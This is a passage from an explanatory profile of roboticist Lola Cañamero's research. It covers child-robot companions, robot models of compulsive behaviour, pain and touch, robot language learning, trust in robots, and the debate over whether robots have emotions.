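The 2014 study was part of ALIZ-E, a project on robots that could keep up a relationship with a child over several days. It ran from March 2010 to August 2014, according to Up2Europe's *Adaptive Strategies for Sustainable Long-Term Social Interaction*. According to CORDIS's *From theory to practice*, the researchers planned to test their systems with children in hospital for diabetes treatment, for up to five days or possibly longer. The *ALIZ-E* page from DFKI, the German AI research centre that took part, lists the University of Plymouth as coordinator and Hertfordshire and Milan's San Raffaele centre among the partners. Neither page gives Cañamero's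 formal title in the project, which comes from her own biography.

Keeping a child interested in a robot for days is harder than attracting the child's interest. Cañamero told BBC Future in 2014 that children are generally willing to suspend disbelief when they first meet a robot, but that this may not last unless the interactions are varied enough. She, Hiolle and others later wrote an ALIZ-E paper on switching between several activities to keep young users engaged.

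Cañamero and Matthew Lewis also designed Robin, a Nao with a simulated form of diabetes. In February 2016, the BBC reported on the £5,800 robot and credited them with designing and writing its character. They had published a study of Robin's approach in 2015 with Elettra Oleari and Clara Pozzi. The stated aim was to support "self-efficacy" in children with diabetes, meaning their belief that they can manage things themselves. A child used to being the patient can presumably gain some of that confidence by helping a robot with the same condition.

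Robin's design drew on the same ideas as the robots that had to keep themselves fed. Cañamero and Lewis ran their pleasure experiments on a Nao because they intended to include the pleasure model in Robin. A simulated hormone also changed how Robin expressed itself. Cañamero argued that people more readily treat a robot as an agent if it has its own needs and sometimes turns away from them to attend to those needs. This approach seems well suited to a robot that is supposed to be ill.

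### Compulsive behaviour

Some of Cañamero's earlier robots had failed in ways that resembled human problems, like the LEGO robot that kept pushing against a wall. She and Lewis studied this kind of failure directly in a project, funded by the University of Hertfordshire, on robots as models of mental disorders.

The psychiatrist Naomi Fineberg worked with them on a model of obsessive-compulsive spectrum disorders, conditions in which people have recurring unwanted thoughts or feel driven to repeat certain actions. Their 2019 paper, listed in the University of Hertfordshire archive, covered the design framework, the robot and the first experiments. In an interview with CY Initiative, Cañamero said she worked with psychiatrists to find out how a robot model could help people understand such disorders.

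Lewis and Cañamero published a second paper that year on stress, one possible mechanism behind compulsive behaviour. According to the abstract on ExpertFile, they used a robot to study how compulsive behaviour interacts with stress from inside and outside the robot. A robot is useful here because an experimenter can vary the two kinds of stress separately, which is difficult with a patient.

*New Scientist* reported in March 2020 that a robot mimicking the behaviour of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder could help explain what drives the condition and improve its treatment. Any benefit for treatment would be indirect. If a psychiatrist suspects that a mechanism causes compulsions, researchers can use a robot to test whether that mechanism is enough to produce repetitive behaviour, and under what conditions. The test can't show that the same mechanism is at work in a patient, because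 different causes can produce the same behaviour. A robot also can't report what an intrusive thought is like, so its designers have to decide what counts as an obsession.

Cañamero had raised a similar concern about robot models of the brain, asking which properties would justify calling part of a program an "amygdala" and how misleading the name might be. One could ask the same about calling a robot "compulsive".

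### A robot with six legs

Luke Hickton returned to the question behind Feelix of how little a robot needs to express emotion. He used a hexapod, a six-legged robot that expressed its state through body movement. With Lewis, Kheng Koay and Cañamero, he asked whether people respond more helpfully to the robot when it expresses affect. Their 2020 paper outlines two experiments, in which 9 and 180 participants watched expressive and non-expressive hexapods perform various scenes.

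In another paper from the same year, Hickton, Lewis and Cañamero asked how much emotion can be conveyed through arousal alone. Cañamero considered robots especially good for studying this, because researchers can build one that varies only in arousal, while a person's expression usually shows pleasure or displeasure as well. Participants in the hexapod experiments watched the robots without handling them, whereas visitors in the Science Museum study had comforted the Aibo through physical contact.

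## What is her role at Cergy, and what does she argue about emotions in robots?

In September 2020 Cañamero moved to CY Cergy Paris Université, north-west of Paris, as professor and chair in neuroscience and robotics. The chair was one of ten the university's CY Initiative had launched since 2018 to attract leading researchers. She joined the Neurocybernetics team at ETIS, which works on artificial intelligence and robotics inspired by biology.

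She already had links with Cergy. The university had taken part in FEELIX GROWING, which she coordinated from Hertfordshire. Philippe Gaussier, a roboticist at Cergy, had co-edited the 2006 workshop proceedings in which Cañamero and Arnaud Blanchard published a paper on exploration and imitation.

Under the chair, she studies what she calls affective cognition, meaning emotion and thinking treated as one interacting system. In her 2021 interview with CY Initiative, she said her models did not yet account for cultural differences and that she wanted to add them. For example, cultures differ in what they consider appropriate behaviour, and a person's place in a hierarchy can affect a decision. She also wanted to know which parts of human emotion a robot should copy. Some features of emotional expression may be evolutionary leftovers that no longer serve a purpose for people, and a robot would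 have no reason to reproduce them.

### Directing ETIS

ETIS is a joint laboratory of the university, the engineering school ENSEA and the French national research centre CNRS. It dates from 1990 and has about 170 members in four teams, according to ENSEA's *The ETIS laboratory*. Much of its work, such as research on 6G networks, cryptography and cultural heritage, is far from Cañamero's own.

Cañamero was deputy director of the ETIS laboratory, under Olivier Romain, when it produced a booklet on ten of its women scientists. CY Cergy Paris Université reported on the booklet in a May 2023 news item, *ETIS, Ten Inspiring Women Scientists*. By April 2024 the ETIS home page listed her as director, and ENSEA still listed her in that post in April 2026.

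In the booklet, Cañamero said that very few women work on robots that make their own decisions, and that she had been the only woman at some conferences. By contrast, many women attend conferences on social robotics, which deals with robots that interact with people. When she says she works in robotics, people assume she means social robotics, and she called this a prejudice that has to change. She also thought it very important that someone tell a young woman she can do it.

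She signed the foreword with Romain and Katerina Tzompanaki, the laboratory's lead for equality. It reports that in 2021 women held 32.7% of the permanent research posts at ETIS, compared with 22.6% across the CNRS institute for information sciences. Women made up only 19.1% of first-year computer science students, so the shortage begins well before anyone applies for a research post.

### Pain and touch

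In 2021 Cañamero advertised for doctoral students to work on pain and pleasure in robots. The ETIS call, *Pain and Pleasure in the Motivation-Emotion-Cognition Loop*, proposed to model both as simulated hormones acting on a robot's internal physiology, as in her earlier work. The models were meant to help researchers test theories of pain and pleasure, to support therapies for conditions such as addiction, compulsions and chronic pain, and to give robots subtler ways of making decisions.

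The first result on pain came two years later, in *The effects of stress and predation on pain perception in robots* (2023), which Cañamero wrote with Louis L'Haridon. Pain usually signals damage, but stress can change how much an injury hurts, and chronic pain can bear little relation to any injury. L'Haridon and Cañamero gave a robot a synthetic version of the stress hormone cortisol, which altered its perception of pain while it looked for resources and tried to survive. They tested the robot in environments that varied in how much predation it faced and when.

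Cortisol helped when predators and other stressful dangers were common, but was less useful when they were rare. As with the earlier prey robot, caution reduces feeding time, which is not worthwhile where there are few predators. The result with rare dangers may matter more for the medical aim, since chronic pain is also a response that no longer fits the danger. But the robot did not have chronic pain, and the experiment is still far from providing a therapy.

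Cañamero worked with L'Haridon, Raphaël Bergoin, Baljinder Singh Bal and Mehdi Abdelwahed on *The Emergence of a Complex Representation of Touch* (2024), which examines how a robot could form a sense of its own body. Infrared sensors sent readings to a neural network, which developed a spatial representation of the body as someone interacted with the robot. Her publication list on the French research archive HAL also includes a 2024 conference paper on people's sense of control during physical, affective interaction with a robot.

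Touch is also the subject of a project with FEMTO-ST, a research institute in Besançon. FEMTO-ST's *Embodied Perception in Modular Soft Robots for Affective and Social Human–Robot Interaction*, a call for a doctoral student, lists Cañamero as one of three supervisors. The student is to 3D-print soft robots with sensors in their flexible parts to detect bending and touch, and the robots should also move expressively. The call cites work from October 2025, so the project is recent.

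### Learning each other's meaning

Cañamero had used attachment to study how a caregiver helps a robot learn. At ETIS she also worked with Zakaria Lemhaouri and Laura Cohen on language in robots, starting from the idea that infants use their first words to get what they need. The caregiver has to learn too, because nobody knows in advance what the robot's sounds will mean.

*A Human-Robot Mutual Learning System with Affect-Grounded Language Acquisition* (2023) described a first version of the set-up, with a robot whose vocabulary resembled a babbling infant's. A larger experiment followed at the University of Gothenburg, where Cañamero's former doctoral student Imran Khan then worked. Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues, including Khan, Lemhaouri, Cohen and Cañamero, tested 28 people with a simulated robot on a laptop and reported the results in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic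 Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024).

The robot had three needs, thirst, hunger and curiosity, which grew at different rates. It picked the most urgent one and said "bada", "paba" or "wada". The person then pressed a key to offer a drink, a cookie or a teddy bear. The right object earned the robot a reward of 1 and the wrong one a reward of −1, and for each need the robot came to prefer the sound that had brought the right object. If it said "bada" when hungry and received the cookie, it would be more likely to say "bada" the next time it was hungry, and the person would have some reason to think "bada" meant cookie.

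The researchers tested whether the robot's reactions could speed this up. One version of the robot made a different gesture for each need the person satisfied, and the other made one of the same gestures at random. Psychologists call the first method differential outcomes training, and earlier studies had found that people learn faster and more accurately when each correct answer has its own reward. The researchers also compared a robot that always used its preferred sound with one that tried a random sound 10% of the time.

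Everyone did all four combinations, with 25 trials in each. The researchers dropped the first trial and divided the rest into three blocks of eight. The average rewards they reported correspond to these shares of correct objects:

| Gestures | Choice of sound | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different for each need | Always the preferred one | 45% | 74% |
| Different for each need | Sometimes random | 40% | 65% |
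| Random | Always the preferred one | 50% | 58% |
| Random | Sometimes random | 48% | 63% |

Guessing among three objects would be right a third of the time. In the last block, people did significantly better with the robot whose gestures matched its needs (p = 0.017). One of the other statistics reported with this result can't be right, but the effect size is consistent with the p-value, so the result is probably still valid.

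The evidence that random sounds helped is weaker. Heikkinen and colleagues concluded that they did, because performance with random gestures improved significantly over time only when the robot also tried random sounds. But a significant improvement in only one condition doesn't show that the two conditions differ. When the researchers compared them directly in the last block, they found no significant effect of random sounds, and with matching gestures, performance ended lower when the robot tried random sounds. They suggested that two or three random sounds per session were too few to make a difference.

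Many participants did not enjoy the task. Eleven called it confusing and eight frustrating, while eight called it fun. Some found "bada" and "paba" too alike, and others pressed the wrong key. The researchers took these complaints seriously because they hope to use the method in long courses of cognitive therapy, where people often drop out. The set-up also lacked the touch and shared space that Cañamero values in robots.

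### Can a person trust a robot?

Cañamero's work with social scientists led to a paper on trust in July 2025. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers in social robotics too easily assume that trust in a robot works like trust between people. The paper does not report an experiment. It brought together eight researchers from ETIS, Université Paris 8 and the computer science institute Inria. The French research agency funded the work through its "O2R" robotics programme, which also covers the soft-robot project.

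In their account, trust between people has four conditions that a robot does not meet:

- **Reciprocity.** Both sides take on commitments, and trust changes what each may expect of the other.
- **The possibility of betrayal.** A robot can disappoint someone by breaking down, but it cannot betray them.
- **Submission to another's judgement.** Someone who relies on a person remains the judge of what that person does. Someone who trusts a person gives up part of that role.
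- **Claims on each other.** A person can demand to be treated properly by someone they trust, but it would be odd to demand this of a robot.

A sociologist could therefore say that roboticists who think they are studying trust are really studying reliance, the attitude people have towards a dependable tool. Schäfer and colleagues hold the main opposing view, that trust can be one-way, so a person can trust a robot whether or not it can trust anyone.

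The argument about betrayal is weaker than it looks. Wacquez and colleagues say that betrayal requires both self-interest and an intention to harm, but someone who sells a friend's secret may only want the money. Cañamero's robots also come closer to self-interest than most robots do, since they have their own needs and may leave a person to meet those needs. Whether this could ever count as betrayal depends on what else a self needs, which the paper does not discuss.

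The researchers wanted to keep the word "trust" but proposed a broader meaning that can include machines, in which trust is a way of engaging with a situation without first thinking it through. They also wanted roboticists to consider trust in institutions, because people may judge a robot partly by the organisation that built or installed it.

The researchers recommended that robots learn to notice when trust is failing and respond, for example by apologising or explaining. A robot could combine several signals to detect failing trust. Earlier studies had distinguished trust from mistrust with 84% accuracy using facial features and 68% using heart rate, but a person may smile while feeling uneasy. The researchers left open whether robots need this ability at all. People might accept a robot with no social intelligence in many settings.

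### What would make it an emotion?

People often react to a robot's failures much as they would to a person's, but their reactions do not show what is going on inside the robot. The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs made a similar point about emotion in 2003. He thought that reproducing emotional behaviour was not enough for researchers to attribute emotions and feelings to a robot. The robot must also be situated in the world and built internally in ways "relevantly similar to humans". Adolphs argued that robotics can teach us something new about emotions only if engineers build an internal architecture that does more than fool people.

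Feelix, which had no needs, would fail this test. In her 2019 review, Cañamero argued that her later robots meet the demand for an internal architecture. They have what she calls "internal" as well as "external" embodiment, which means a physiology to keep in balance and a body that moves around. An emotion in such a robot changes how it deals with its needs, whether or not anyone is watching.

The argument then depends on what "relevantly similar" means. Cañamero followed Nico Frijda in looking for similarities in the situation, whatever the robot is made of. Like people, a robot can have limited energy, several concerns at once and an uncertain environment that it shares with others. If it also has mechanisms that perform some of the functions of emotions, such as signalling that an event matters and changing its priorities, it partly has emotions "from a functional point of view".

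This standard may be too broad. A phone that dims its screen and shuts down background tasks when its battery is low has detected a problem and reallocated its resources, but few people would say that it is even partly afraid. Cañamero could answer that the phone does only a small part of what Frijda described and does not have to act in the world to keep itself running. That is reasonable, but it makes having emotions a matter of degree, and she does not say how much is enough.

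She also warned against a circular argument, in which a researcher defines emotion by three features, calls anything with those features an emotion and excludes everything else. People argue this way if they define emotions by features of the human brain and then announce that robots have none. So does a roboticist who writes Frijda's functions into a program and then announces that it has emotions, and Gridland came close to this. Cañamero proposes drawing the criteria from a comparison across several disciplines as well as from the theory itself. This would make it harder to choose a definition that suits one's own machine, but the disciplines disagree about what emotions are, so researchers would still have to choose among their definitions.

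Cañamero also drew on a distinction made by Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, between models that only simulate something and models that are examples of it. A weather program predicts the weather but doesn't produce it, while an artificial satellite obeys the same laws as a moon and in that sense is one. Cañamero put computational models of emotion in the first group and her robots in the second.

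That seems right for some parts of the robots and doubtful for others. When two of them collided over a food patch, they really blocked each other's way. But the energy they gained there was only a number in a program, and a robot that "died" could start again in the next trial. Her robots are therefore partly simulations, and the simulated part includes the needs her argument depends on.

None of this implies that a robot feels anything. Adolphs asked about both emotions and feelings, but Cañamero's reply concerns what emotions do. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux had earlier taken a similar approach to how brains process fear. He included unconscious emotional functions, which allowed him to compare humans with other animals. One can accept Cañamero's whole functional account and still believe that a robot feels nothing when its "pain" rises. Someone who thinks emotion requires feeling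 will say that she has modelled something else, and her experiments cannot settle that disagreement.

### Useful to science and useful as machines

The functional claim matters for research even if the question about feelings stays open. LeDoux had proposed that the brain handles a threat along two routes, one fast and one slower. Others think there are many routes, or that the difference lies in the kind of visual detail the brain processes. Cañamero suggested building these rival hypotheses into robots and comparing their behaviour under different conditions.

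Cañamero wants robots to be more than a tool for other sciences. In her February 2021 lecture at CY Cergy Paris University, she argued that giving robots emotions makes sense in its own right, because it can make them more adaptable and better "coupled" with the people and places around them. For instance, a robot that notices danger has to decide how to respond and how to deal with the people nearby.

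Cañamero told CY Initiative that she expected small robots that perform specific services to become more common. Some were already in people's homes, she said, and many were not shaped like humans at all. She contrasted this vision with the science-fiction robots people often think of, which want to dominate the world. She said that most of her own work had been basic research, but that companies need solid research to build on. In the ETIS booklet, she said that even the best robots in the world are pointless if neither users nor other scientists have a use for them.
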